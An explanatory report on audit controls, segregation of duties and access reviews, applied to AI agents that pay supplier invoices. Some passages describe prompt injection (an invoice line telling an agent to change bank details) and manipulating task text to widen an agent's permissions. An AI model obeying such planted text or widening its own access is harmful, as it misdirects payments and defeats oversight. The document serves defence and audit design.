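# IT general controls, segregation of duties and software-bot audits as precedents for AI agent permissions

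## What do auditors check when they review access to a company's systems?

Accountants call the procedures a company uses to prevent or detect error and fraud "internal controls". Examples include a second signature on large payments, a monthly comparison of the company's cash records with its bank statement, and program code that blocks an invoice with no matching order. Most internal controls now run inside software or rely on figures from it, so an auditor checking whether the accounts are trustworthy also has to find out who can log in to that software and what each login allows. These access reviews first covered human users and later included programs with their own logins. Companies now face the same questions about AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools and accounts.

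A hypothetical company pays 10,000 supplier invoices a month, averaging $2,000 each, for a total of $20 million. Five employees share the work behind each payment: one creates the supplier's record, including the bank details, another raises the purchase order, a third records the receipt of the goods, a fourth enters the invoice, and a fifth releases the payment. Auditors call this split segregation of duties. It is needed because anyone who could both create a supplier and release a payment could invent a supplier and pay themselves. The accounting software also runs a three-way match, which blocks a payment if the order, receipt and invoice disagree. Management now plans to give all five duties to an AI agent.

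### Why companies report on their controls

In the United States, the law behind these reviews is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Congress passed it after accounting failures at Enron, WorldCom and other companies, which began in 2001 and led to bankruptcies. Section 404, as set out in the U.S. Code subchapter *Enhanced Financial Disclosures*, requires management to state in each annual report that it is responsible for adequate internal control over financial reporting, and to assess how effective that control was at the end of the fiscal year. The company's outside auditor must then attest to the assessment. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit body that inspects audit firms and writes their standards under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

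Every public company must give investors the management assessment, but only some also need the auditor's attestation. According to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, a company needs the attestation once public investors hold shares worth at least $700 million, or at least $75 million if its annual revenue is $100 million or more. Newly listed "emerging growth companies" are exempt for up to five years. GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost its exemption. The benefit to investors is harder to measure. Among 100 companies that had restated their accounts, 73 percent of the exempt ones reported both ineffective control and material weaknesses (serious control failings, defined below), compared with 59 percent of the others. But GAO cautions that the results can't be generalized to other companies,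 and exempt companies tend to be smaller.

The attestation may soon cover far fewer companies. On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed requiring it only for companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares and five years of reporting. About 60 percent of the companies now subject to it would become exempt, according to Perry, Walsh and Zepralka (2026), in *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal as drafted, estimates that roughly 1,600 companies would. He notes that even GE Vernova, with $144 billion of publicly held shares, would be exempt because it has not yet reported as a separate company for five years. The proposal was still pending at the end of October. Management would still have to make its own assessment, so companies would still have to review access, but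 outside auditors would check the result at fewer of them.

### How the audit proceeds

Auditors who give an opinion on a company's controls follow the PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), an amended version of which takes effect on December 15, 2026. They combine this work with the audit of the financial statements and proceed from the top down. They start with those statements and company-wide controls, such as board oversight, then narrow to particular accounts and the claims implicit in them, for instance that a recorded debt to a supplier exists. After that, they choose which controls to test. They can ignore a control if its failure could not plausibly lead to a material error, meaning one large enough to matter to investors.

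An auditor will often do a walkthrough to see where such an error could arise, following one transaction from its origin to the company's books. At the invoice company, she would pick one invoice and trace it back to the order and forward to the bank payment, using the same screens and documents as the staff. At each important step, she would ask the person who does the work what the procedure requires, and her questions would cover more than that one invoice.

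These checks provide what auditors call reasonable assurance, which falls short of certainty. The PCAOB standard attributes this to limits of internal control: people make mistakes, employees can collude, and managers can override procedures.

### The controls underneath the other controls

The three-way match and the approval limit apply to individual payments. IT general controls cover access, program changes, program development and computer operations, and the reliability of all other automated controls depends on them. Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12*, auditors should understand the general controls that matter to a company's automated controls before they assess the risk of error.

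Access controls determine who can log in and what they can do. They cover granting permissions, removing them when someone changes jobs or leaves, and the few powerful accounts whose holders can change everyone else's permissions. Controls over program changes prevent anyone from altering live software without approval and a test by someone other than the programmer. Controls over program development set similar requirements for new systems, bought or built, before they go live. Computer operations covers the daily running of systems, such as the overnight payment file and transfers between systems, and what staff do when a job fails partway through.

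Auditors don't look at invoices when they review access, so it is easy to underrate the review's importance. *From Theory to Practice* (2026), a webcast by the accounting firm KPMG for people who manage Sarbanes-Oxley work, gives an example of why it matters. A company uses a central login system, such as Microsoft's Active Directory, to confirm who each user is for nearly all its applications. The login system contains no dollar amounts. The accounting system allows only managers to approve invoices over $10,000. An administrator of the login system assigns the finance director's permissions to his own account, logs in to the accounting system and approves fraudulent payments. The approval rule works as programmed, but it relies on false information about who is logged in.

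Every other rule that depends on identity fails at the same time. At the invoice company, the administrator could take over the permissions of both the employee who creates suppliers and the one who releases payments, so the five duties would no longer be separated in practice. An auditor who tested only the accounting system would find nothing wrong with it, which is why KPMG includes the login system in the audit. The firm will leave out a program that only carries sales files from shops to the accounting system, provided that a check at the receiving end, such as a record count, would expose any loss or tampering.

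A failure in program changes has a similar effect. Suppose a developer can change the live three-way match without approval and widens its tolerance from 1 percent to 50 percent. The match still runs every night without an error message, but it now lets through invoices up to 50 percent above the order. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors can generally expect an automated control to carry less risk than a manual one, but only if the general controls around it work. The same condition applies before they may test an automated control once and rely on the result in later years.

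### Design, operation and evidence

Auditors test a control's design and its operating effectiveness separately. The design is effective if the control would prevent or detect a material error when competent people with the right authority operate it as prescribed. The control operates effectively if it works as designed and the person performing it has that competence and authority.

The rule that a manager must approve any invoice over $10,000 can fail in its design or in its operation. If a clerk can enter a $30,000 bill as four invoices of $7,500, the design is at fault, even if the software applies the limit correctly. If the software catches split invoices but the manager gives the clerk her password before going on holiday, the rule is well designed but has failed in operation.

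The PCAOB standard ranks four kinds of test by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce, from weakest to strongest: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance. Suppose the invoice company promises to close each leaver's account within a day of departure, and has a supervisor compare the list of leavers with the list of open accounts each month. The auditor can ask the IT manager whether this happens (inquiry). She can watch an administrator close an account (observation), though people tend to follow procedure when an auditor is in the room. She can check the personnel department's list of leavers against the system's records of when each account closed (inspection). Or she can repeat the supervisor's comparison from the original lists and see whether she finds the same leftover accounts (re-performance).

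Asking staff about a control is never enough on its own to conclude that it works, yet auditors still rely on such inquiry. KPMG describes several findings from inspections of audit firms' work. At an industrial manufacturer, the auditors accepted a manager's explanation of how the company reviewed program changes without inspecting evidence of the reviews. They also did not check whether developers were testing their own changes. At a life sciences company, a different team concluded from logs that nobody had made unauthorized changes to the approval path for accounting entries. But the logs covered only IT staff, so they would not have shown changes by the company's controller, a senior accountant who also had administrative rights. In a third case, the auditors assumed that controls were uniform across 47 subsidiaries with about 30 different IT systems, tested 11 of the systems, and extended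 the conclusion to the rest.

The auditor's opinion on internal control refers to a single date, the end of the fiscal year, but she needs evidence that the controls worked for a sufficient period before it. If she also wants to rely on a control when auditing the year's figures, so that she can check fewer individual payments, she needs evidence that it worked throughout the period for which she relies on it. A control can be effective overall despite an occasional deviation.

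### From deficiency to material weakness

A deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not let staff prevent or detect errors in time during their normal work. Most deficiencies are minor. A "significant deficiency" is serious enough to merit the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting. A material weakness is more serious still. It is a deficiency, or several taken together, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will not be prevented or detected. If a company has even one material weakness, the auditor must issue an adverse opinion, the formal finding that the company's internal control is not effective.

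Suppose an error of $5 million would be material for the invoice company, and three clerks kept their logins for two weeks after leaving. If those logins only let them enter invoices, which other people then had to match and pay, the auditor would probably record only a deficiency. If the logins let them create suppliers and release payments, the exposure over two weeks is around $10 million, and the problem may be a material weakness. This is true even though none of the three logged in, because severity under the PCAOB standard depends on what could reasonably have happened and how large it could have been.

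Management might answer that a director reviews the list of payments every week. Auditors call this a compensating control, which reduces a risk when the preferred control is absent or impractical, and they have to take it into account. The review only helps if it is detailed enough to catch improper payments of a material amount. Checking only the weekly total is not enough, because payments to an invented supplier with plausible invoices would barely change it.

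Auditors also may not conclude that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts; they have to test the control directly. If a company defends its new payment system by pointing to a first quarter without errors, it has shown little about whether the system's controls would have stopped one.

### Bots and agents

A software bot is a program that repeats fixed steps in other applications as a human user would, a technique called robotic process automation (RPA). At the invoice company, a bot might open each emailed invoice, copy the supplier number, date and amount into the accounting screen and press "save". It needs a login to do this, so it has what auditors call a non-human account, and somebody must grant and review that account's permissions.

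An AI agent also needs a login, but nobody writes out its steps in advance. The finance manager might tell it to pay all valid invoices due this week and to query anything odd. The agent then decides which records to open, whether a $40 mismatch is a freight charge or a mistake, and whom to email about it. It may decide well, but in the old process the five employees made these decisions.

Two differences between bots and agents matter for an access review. The first is that an agent is non-deterministic, meaning it can act differently on the same input. It may pay an invoice on Monday but query an identical one on Tuesday. A bot will treat both the same way if its code and the screens it uses haven't changed, so an auditor who has seen it handle a type of invoice correctly has good reason to expect the same result next month. Seeing an agent handle one correctly gives her less assurance,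 because it may act differently next time.

The second difference is that an agent acts on instructions in natural language. Changing what a bot does requires changing its code, which triggers the approvals and tests in the program change controls, but typing a sentence may be enough to change what an agent does. That sentence could come from a supplier's email or invoice as well as from the finance manager. For example, a line at the foot of an invoice might ask the reader to update the supplier's bank details. A bot that only copies three fields from the invoice would not act on that line. An agent may treat it as an instruction, and can carry it out if its account has permission to edit supplier records.

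AS 2201 doesn't mention bots or agents, and its categories fit bots much better than agents. It distinguishes controls that a person performs, for which the auditor considers the person's competence and authority, from automated controls, for which the auditor considers whether the program has changed. The agent at the invoice company would exercise judgment like a person but run as software. The easiest way to install it would be to give it a single account with the permissions for all five duties, a combination no employee of the company has ever held.

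## How is privileged access reviewed, and what changes when an AI agent holds it?

Privileged access lets its holder change systems, permissions or important data beyond an ordinary user's reach. At the invoice company, the administrator who can reassign anyone's permissions has it, and so does the database administrator who can edit the supplier table without opening the accounting software. An agent with all five payment duties would have it too, since it could change a supplier's bank details and then send money to the new account. *Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives account management and database administration as examples of privileged roles. A company that works from those examples could easily classify the agent as an accounts payable user and leave it off its list of privileged accounts.

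The two controls in the catalogue that matter most here are AC-2 and AC-6. AC-2, on account management, covers accounts from request to removal. AC-6, on least privilege, limits users and processes acting on their behalf to the access their tasks require. An AI agent fits the description of such a process. NIST lets each organization set many of the numbers, such as how often to review accounts and how quickly to close them, and the auditor tests against those numbers. GAO's *FISCAM* (2026), a manual for auditors of federal information systems, turns the controls into audit procedures. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Auditing Identity and Access Management, 2nd Edition* (2024) covers much of the same material for organizations' own audit staff.

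### The review, step by step

The auditor first needs a complete list of accounts, preferably one that the system generated. *Finding the Dirt in the Windows Control Environment*, an article from the IT auditors' professional association ISACA, warns that an administrator asked for "user accounts" may take the request literally and leave out service accounts, the logins that programs use. Companies often lose track of these. *Establish and Maintain an Inventory of Service Accounts*, a scoring rule for the CIS Critical Security Controls, gives a failing score if the inventory was last updated more than three months ago.

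To review the invoice agent's access, the auditor needs more than a list from the accounting system, because the agent may also have a mailbox, a key to the bank's payment service and access to a folder of contracts. The auditor can find these by checking which credential (a password, key or other proof of identity) each of the agent's tools uses.

Next she matches each account to a named owner and an approved request. AC-2 calls for account managers and for approval of every new account. The IIA adds that an automated login should have a person responsible for its configuration and operation. At the invoice company, the IT department may have installed the agent while the finance manager gives it work, and each may assume that the other is responsible for it. She also needs to check that the approved request covers the account's current permissions. Suppose the finance manager approved a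 pilot in March in which the agent only read invoices, and in June an engineer added the right to release payments so that a demonstration would run. The account would have an owner and an approved request, but no approval to release payments.

AC-6 requires organizations to check periodically whether users still need their access, a practice known as access recertification. This check is harder for an agent than for a clerk. The company has usually documented which permissions a clerk's job requires, so an auditor can compare those with the permissions the clerk has in the system. An agent's job description may be a single line, such as "process supplier invoices", which would justify almost any permission in the accounting system. A record of the permissions the agent has used is better evidence of what it needs. If it changed the bank details of 40 suppliers last month while handling 10,000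 invoices, it needs that permission, but only for about 0.4 percent of its work. The company could switch the permission off the rest of the time.

The auditor then looks at how the company stores and replaces credentials. Under GAO's manual, shared passwords and passwords written into program code both need special approval. The company should also change a shared password promptly whenever someone leaves the group. For passwords in general, the manual gives a change every 30 to 90 days as an example. With an agent, the auditor also needs to check the text the model reads when it starts a task, because an engineer in a hurry may paste the bank key there and the model could later copy it into an email.

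Some designs avoid this by keeping the key away from the model. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes systems in which a separate program holds the key, checks each request and carries out the operation. The agent can request a payment, for example, without seeing the key. This prevents theft of the key, but the program can still carry out a bad request that passes its checks.

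AC-6 requires a log of privileged actions, and AC-2 requires monitoring for atypical use. NIST's examples of atypical use, access at unusual times or from unusual places, work well for monitoring people. But an agent may work at 3 a.m. every night from the same data center, so the company needs alerts based on what the agent does, such as changing a supplier's bank details and then paying that supplier within the hour. The auditor also checks that somebody reads the alerts and that the agent's own account cannot delete them.

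The last step is to remove accounts that are no longer needed. Comparing open accounts with the list of leavers will never catch an agent, because agents aren't on that list. An agent's account becomes unnecessary when a pilot ends or a newer agent takes over. *AC-2(3) Account Management*, a rule at Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, shows how one organization filled in the details that NIST leaves open. The university disables an account within 24 hours if it has expired, violates policy, no longer has an associated user or has been inactive for 180 days. The associated-user condition could catch an agent whose owner has left, provided the company recorded an owner. The inactivity condition could easily miss an abandoned agent, because one that still checks a mailbox every minute is never inactive.

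Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted. If the bank has received a payment instruction, the company has to contact the bank.

### Whose login does the agent use?

An auditor can attribute an action to someone only if she knows who was using the account. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper on access control by Saltzer and Schroeder, calls the entity to which a computer system grants permissions a "principal", and describes it as the "unit of accountability". When a company installs an agent, it has to decide whether the agent will share someone else's principal or have its own.

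The quickest option is to let the agent use the finance manager's login. Every action then appears under his name. If $30,000 goes to the wrong supplier, the log can't show whether he or the agent sent it, so he could make the payment himself and blame the agent. The agent can also do everything he can, including approving invoices over $10,000 and sending email as him, and it will gain any permission he gets later. AC-6 has an optional rule that software should not run with higher privileges than the person using it. This arrangement satisfies that rule but still violates least privilege, because paying invoices takes far fewer permissions than running a finance department.

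A shared service account keeps the agent's actions apart from the manager's, but it mixes them with those of other users. Suppose the agent, an older software bot and two engineers all log in with the same account. If the log shows that the account changed a supplier's bank details, any of the four could have made the change. NIST advises organizations to consider this lack of accountability before they allow shared accounts. A shared account also tends to accumulate every permission that any of its users has ever needed.

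Giving the agent its own service account solves the first problem, but people may be able to use the agent to do things their own accounts don't allow. A clerk who is only allowed to enter invoices could ask the agent to release a payment, which the agent's account has permission to do. NIST describes the same risk for ordinary software, where people who run a program with higher privileges than their own may indirectly get more access than the organization gave them. The log would record that the agent released the payment, but it might not record that the clerk asked for it.

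Delegated authority deals with this better. The agent has its own identity, and the finance manager delegates some of his permissions to it for each task he assigns. The agent presents a credential that identifies both of them and lists the permitted actions. A log entry can read "invoice agent, for the finance manager, released payment 4417". If the company builds the system properly, a permission works only when the agent is eligible to hold it, the manager has it himself, and he has delegated it. The clerk can't get payment rights through the agent, because she has none to delegate. Zhou and Zhang also describe credentials with cryptographic limits, so that an agent passing work to another agent can narrow the permissions but not widen them.

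This arrangement gives the auditor the clearest attribution and the tightest limits of the four, but the credential can omit details of the approval. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user lets an agent send a particular summary to Alice, and the system issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service can check the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. At the invoice company, the same problem would arise if a manager approved $2,000 for one supplier and the credential permitted releasing payments without specifying the amount or supplier.

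Limits can also fail when several agents share a task. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. A shared record prevents this by having each agent reserve part of the total before it acts. An auditor who checks only the agents' credentials would miss the extra purchase, because a valid credential doesn't prove that the user still authorizes the action. The log also wouldn't show whether an agent made a payment because of the manager's instruction or because of a sentence in a supplier's invoice.

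### Why companies grant access by role

Saltzer and Schroeder argued that every program and user should work with the fewest privileges needed for the job, because this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege. Half a century later, most companies still apply the principle rather loosely. They define a role such as "accounts payable clerk", decide which permissions it needs, and give all of them to everyone in that role. A clerk who only needs to enter invoices today can also correct them, print reports and look up suppliers.

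Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, attributes this compromise to the effort of changing a person's access for every task. A rough calculation for the invoice company supports this explanation. If an administrator needed two minutes to grant and then withdraw access for each of 10,000 invoices, the work would take 333 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs.

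Noyan argues that agents remove this obstacle. Their tasks arrive as text, so a program can read each one, predict which permissions it needs and issue only those. This takes a fraction of a second, and the permissions expire when the task ends. The agent cannot misuse a permission it never received, however capable it is and whatever it has read.

The text of a task may not determine what the task needs. "Pay all valid invoices due this week and query anything odd" could require almost nothing beyond reading and paying, or it could require writing to 30 suppliers. Zhou and Zhang similarly point out that the permissions needed depend on the agent's plan. An agent might check a suspicious invoice against the company's own records, or it might send the whole supplier file to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan, though the first would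 do the job with less disclosure. They therefore want the agent to look first for an adequate plan π whose required permissions A(π) all fall within its current grant G, written A(π) ⊆ G, and to ask for more permissions only if it finds none.

### A test of access by task

Noyan tested the idea on 600 office tasks at a company with six departments, all of them invented. Each task had a label listing the minimum permissions it required, out of 15. He weighted the permissions by risk, giving four of them 3 points each, eight 2 points each and three 1 point each, so an agent with all 15 had an exposure of 31 points.

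Noyan compared a fixed set of permissions for each department, a proxy for role-based access, with a classifier that predicts permissions from the task description. The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. He trained it on 500 of the tasks and measured the results on the other 100.

| Access the agent receives | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
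|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 0% | 0% |
| The department's role | 27.9% | 2% |
| The classifier's prediction | 84.2% | 21% |
| Only what both allow | 84.4% | 23% |

The headline reduction of 84.4 percent is measured against an agent with every permission, so it overstates the benefit for a company that already has roles. Against the role alone, the reduction is 78.3 percent, which is still large. The measure also counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 percent. A better measure of excess access is how much of the access left by the classifier was unnecessary, which was only 0.53 of 4.89 points on the average task.

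Some tasks got too many permissions and others too few. The classifier gave 23 percent of tasks at least one permission too many. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model that received six examples and no special training, left only 11 percent of tasks without a permission they needed but gave 42 percent too much access. Noyan could reduce one kind of error by changing how confident the classifier had to be to grant a permission, but this increased the other kind. His strictest setting for RoBERTa cut unnecessary access to 0.42 points but left 27 percent of tasks without a permission they needed.

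Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. Fewer than 10 percent of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and precision, roughly the share of granted permissions that the tasks required, had to be at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions.

Noyan also tried a third layer of fixed rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests. It removed nothing further, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. With the classifier switched off, the rules cut the exposure of three departments' roles by 11.5 to 13.6 percent, but they blocked between 6 and 31 percent of those departments' legitimate tasks. This was because the rules applied to the whole role, which often contained both permissions even when the task used only one. He suggests enforcing the rules when the agent tries to use the second permission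 in a pair, but he didn't test this.

All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the experiment provides little evidence about attacks. Noyan acknowledges that someone who can alter the task description may be able to get the classifier to grant more access. The training and test data covered the same six departments, so it's unclear how well the classifier would handle a new one. I also expect real requests to be messier than invented ones.

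Noyan blames much of the remaining error on the list of permissions. A single permission, "read the database", covered both harmless and confidential data, and it accounted for 34 percent of the weighted excess. The invoice company would have the same problem if "edit supplier record" covered both correcting a phone number and replacing a bank account, because no classifier could grant one without the other until somebody split the permission.

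### Does narrow access make agents useless?

At a rate of 23 percent, 2,300 of the company's 10,000 monthly invoices would stop because the agent lacked a permission, and a finance manager might decide that narrow access defeats the purpose of having an agent. The real number would probably be lower, because invoice work is more repetitive than a mixture of tasks from six departments, and the company could work out most of the required permissions in advance. But even a few hundred stoppages a month would be a nuisance, and the engineers would be under pressure to give the agent access to everything.

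The usual reply is to grant access temporarily. Open Security Architecture, a collection of security design patterns, describes "just-in-time" access, in which an administrator's extra rights exist only while a specific task requires them and then expire automatically. Similarly, an agent that lacks a permission could pause, ask for it, and continue once a person or an approval system has decided, so the missing permission would delay the task instead of making it fail.

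At two minutes each, 2,300 requests would take someone about 77 hours a month, and anyone who approves that many will be tempted to stop reading them. Zhou and Zhang propose reusing one approval for all the actions that carry out the same decision. The finance manager could approve a week's list of suppliers and amounts once, and the agent could then make about 2,500 payments, needing a new approval only to pay someone else or a different amount. They also suggest granting limited access for exploration first. The agent could read the orders and receipts behind an odd invoice, work out what it needs to do, and only then request permission to do it.

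A time limit alone is a weak restriction on an agent because agents work so fast. An employee with payment rights for an hour might release a few dozen payments, while an agent releasing one a second could release 3,600. At the company's average of $2,000 per payment, those would total $7.2 million, above the $5 million that would count as a material error. The grant therefore needs a cap on the number and total value of payments as well as an expiry time.

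Temporary grants help the auditor. Under GAO's manual, she inspects a selection of occasions when someone used temporary or emergency access and checks that each followed the approved procedure. If an agent's sensitive permissions were temporary, she could see who approved each one, for which task and for how long, whereas a standing permission leaves only the original approval, which may be years old. But some tasks require a dangerous permission. If the finance manager asks the agent to update a supplier's bank details, it has to be able to edit them, and narrow access will not help if the new account number comes from a forged letter.

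## Does periodic recertification remove excess access, and can it keep pace with agents?

A permission with no expiry date stays in force until somebody removes it. Companies use access recertification to find permissions that should be removed, and practitioners call each round a campaign.

Suppose the invoice company holds a recertification campaign on June 30. An administrator extracts a list of every account in the accounting system, with its permissions. The company sends each line to someone who should know whether the access is still needed, usually the account holder's supervisor but sometimes the person in charge of the application. That reviewer marks each permission "keep" or "remove". The IT department removes the rejected permissions and extracts the list again to prove it, and a manager signs off on the result.

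The auditor first checks that the list of access under review is complete, because reviewers can't revoke access that isn't on it. She can extract the list herself or compare its number of lines with the live system. In September 2026, FedScoop reported on an audit of US Customs and Border Protection, which had trouble identifying which of its accounts were privileged. More than 76,000 network users could use one highly privileged service account to change passwords and permissions. A reviewer who saw only each employee's own permissions might have missed that access.

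Next she considers the reviewers, who have to be independent and know enough to decide. A manager shouldn't certify his own access, and the engineer who built an agent shouldn't certify the agent's. *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* (Groll, 2025) describes a European company where a manager marked two employees' permissions for removal because both had left during the past month. A system administrator who didn't know they had left approved four other permissions for the same two people.

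Finally, the auditor samples "remove" decisions and checks that those permissions are missing from the second extract. A closed ticket is weaker evidence, since someone may have closed it without removing the access. She also looks for permissions that came back a week later because they belonged to a role that the system reassigns automatically. If a removal took three weeks, she checks whether anyone used the access in the meantime.

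### How often companies have to review access

NIST's AC-2 lets each organization decide how often to review accounts. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires companies that handle card data to review user accounts at least once every six months. For the application and system accounts that software uses, companies choose the interval and justify it in a documented risk analysis. In both cases, management must acknowledge that the access is still appropriate. Both PCI rules were only recommendations until March 31, 2025.

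An agent with its own service account would presumably come under the rule for system accounts, so a company could choose to review it once a year if its risk analysis satisfied the assessor. If the agent used the finance manager's login instead, the six-month rule would apply, but the reviewer would judge whether a finance manager should have those permissions and might not know that an agent was using them.

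Organizations often miss their scheduled access reviews, whatever interval they choose. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags New IRS Security Gaps* reports that GAO auditors found the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, had failed to review user permissions regularly in key financial and personnel systems. The US General Services Administration abandoned its annual reviews of software bots. Organizations also fail to remove leavers' access on time, even though doing so requires almost no judgment. Customs and Border Protection did not promptly disable 20 percent of the departed employees' accounts in the auditors' sample, ExecutiveGov reported. IDM's *IT Governance Lacking in NSW Public Sector* reports that a 2025 audit of 26 large public agencies in New South Wales found five that were late to remove leavers' access.

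### Do reviewers revoke anything?

The company in Groll's study has more than 15,000 employees. In one quarterly campaign, it asked 855 reviewers to make a total of 71,464 decisions about permissions. The reviewers kept 93.9 percent of the permissions, revoked 1.2 percent and never decided on the other 4.8 percent, according to figures that Groll and his colleagues first published in 2021.

A low revocation rate could mean that little of the access was excessive, so judging it requires an estimate of how much was. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten specialists, asked how much access is excessive at medium and large organizations, gave an average answer of 22.8 percent. If that held at Groll's company, about 16,300 of the permissions were excessive and the reviewers removed at most 887 of them, or 5.4 percent. The estimate is only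 ten people's judgment about organizations in general, and a company that reviews access every quarter may have less excess than most. Two of the paper's four authors also work for a firm that sells access review software. Still, the estimate would have to be far too high for reviewers who revoked 1.2 percent of permissions to have removed most of the excess.

Groll and his colleagues also searched for wrong approvals directly. They trained a model on each reviewer's decisions, then had the models vote on other reviewers' cases, giving more weight to models trained on decisions about similar employees and permissions. In one application with 34,744 approvals, this method flagged 33, and experts at the companies involved confirmed that 30 were wrong. The researchers had set it to produce a short list, so the true number of errors could be much higher. Because the models also learned from people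 who approved nearly everything, they are poor at finding mistakes that most reviewers share.

### Why reviewers approve almost everything

Auditors call it rubber-stamping when a reviewer approves access without really examining it. Workload probably explains only some of this. Interviewees in *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014) mentioned workload, technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases, and Baumer's specialists described much the same problems a decade later. But the average reviewer at Groll's company had only 84 decisions to make, perhaps 15 minutes' work for someone who knows the answers. Some will have had far more, but the rest probably had other reasons for rubber-stamping.

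Reviewers often don't know what they are approving. A department head may see a permission called "AP_VND_W2" on the list and have no idea that it allows changes to suppliers' bank details. Reviewers also face very unequal consequences for their mistakes. An employee who loses access she needs will complain the same day, and everyone will know whose fault it was. But if the reviewer approves access she doesn't need, probably nobody will notice, and he shares the blame with everyone who approved it before him. Companies sometimes require a written reason to make reviewers think harder, but when one of Baumer's specialists tried this, a reviewer typed question marks in every box.

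Baumer and colleagues found a bias towards approval even without these pressures. In their experiment, they asked 102 people, mostly students of business computing and IT security, to review 160 permissions at an invented marketing department. Half of the permissions were excessive, and a one-page document contained the information needed to identify them. The 34 participants who saw no preselected answer approved 57.8 percent of the permissions on average, and about a fifth of the access they left in place was excessive. The researchers suggest that people prefer to leave existing arrangements alone.

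For another 34 participants, the software preselected "reject". They revoked 77 permissions on average, compared with 68, but the share of excessive access among the permissions they kept was no lower, and they tended to revoke more permissions that employees needed. If revocations rise after a company changes its review screen, an auditor should therefore check a sample of the decisions before concluding that the reviews have improved.

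Extreme speed is a better warning sign. The time people took in the experiment had no clear relationship with their accuracy overall, but the six who finished within six minutes did much worse than the rest. Most review software records the time of each decision, so the auditor can identify a manager who approved 160 permissions in two minutes and ask somebody else to repeat the review.

Better tools help a little. Jaferian and colleagues tested a new review screen on 340 people and found that it made the work more efficient in five of seven scenarios, but improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another. Some products now also recommend a decision. Microsoft's Access Review Agent bases its recommendations on signals such as whether the user has signed in, whether their employment has ended and what earlier reviewers decided, and a language model writes the explanation. Using earlier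 decisions this way could make one careless approval a reason for the next. Reviewers can also leave excess access in place when the recommendation is correct. Baumer and colleagues found that 17.8 percent of the remaining access was excessive where the preselected answer had been correct, compared with 23.8 percent where it had been wrong.

### How long does excess access last?

Suppose a company reviews access every T days and excess access can arise at any moment. If the next review always catches it, the excess lasts T/2 days on average. With a review every 182 days, the average is 91 days.

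If a reviewer has only a probability p of catching it each time, it takes 1/p reviews on average. The first comes after T/2 days and each later one after another T days, so the average duration is

T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).

If a reviewer catches half of all excess access at each review, that access would stay in place for an average of 273 days. At the 5.4 percent catch rate implied by the specialists' estimate, the average is about nine years, though something else, such as the employee leaving, would probably end the access sooner. The formula also treats reviews as independent, but a manager who approved a permission in January is likely to approve it again in July.

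These numbers may be tolerable for a clerk who never uses the extra permission, but they are worse for an agent that handles every payment. In 91 days the invoice company pays about 30,000 invoices worth $60 million, and an agent with one permission too many could misdirect any of them. To keep the average amount exposed below $5 million, the threshold for a material error, the company would have to review the agent every 15 days, and the reviewer would have to catch the problem every time.

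Some agents will never appear in an access review. A company might create one to clear a backlog and delete it an hour later. If the review lists accounts once every 182 days, or 4,368 hours, it would include only about one in 4,368 such agents. Yet an agent could release thousands of payments in an hour.

An agent that exists all year poses a different problem if engineers keep changing it. If they connect or alter a tool every week, the agent has 26 configurations between half-yearly reviews. The reviewer sees one of them, and her approval is out of date within a week. The company's records would still show a completed review for the whole period.

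### What would a reviewer certify for an agent?

A reviewer checking a clerk's access mostly needs a list of permissions, because she already knows the person and the job. An agent's behaviour can change considerably while its permissions stay the same, so when she reviews an agent she also needs to know how it is set up.

The model version matters because a newer model may use the same permissions differently, and somebody may need to test it again. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent receives before every task, matters too. If an engineer changes "flag any invoice that doesn't match its order" to "resolve mismatches under $500 yourself", the agent will make decisions that used to go to a person, even though its access to the accounting system hasn't changed.

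The reviewer also needs a list of the connected tools and what each one can do. A "supplier lookup" tool may start out read-only and gain an editing function in the vendor's next update. If the tool uses its own credential, this change won't show up among the agent's permissions. The list should also include data sources, because text an agent reads can influence what it does. Connecting the agent to a mailbox that any supplier can email is a significant change, even though it looks like just permission to read email.

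Finally, she has to know who may give the agent instructions. She should compare those people's payment rights with the agent's, so that nobody can use the agent to get around their own limits.

Few people could judge all of this. The finance manager knows whether an agent should settle mismatches under $500 but may not understand what a tool can do, while for the engineer it's the other way round, so each could certify the part they understand. The company could then store a fingerprint of the approved setup, a short code calculated from the model version, prompt, tool definitions and other settings, and compare it every day with one calculated from the running agent. If the two differ, the certificate no longer applies. This check only catches changes the company can see, and an outside vendor might change a model or a tool without changing its version number.

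### Reviewing access when something changes

The fingerprint would let the company review an agent when its setup changes instead of waiting for June 30. The card industry standard already has a similar rule for systems in general. After a significant change, the company must confirm that all applicable requirements are in place on the new or changed systems. Okta's *Security access reviews* describes a feature that automatically starts an access review after a security event, so that someone can check the affected user's access and revoke it if necessary.

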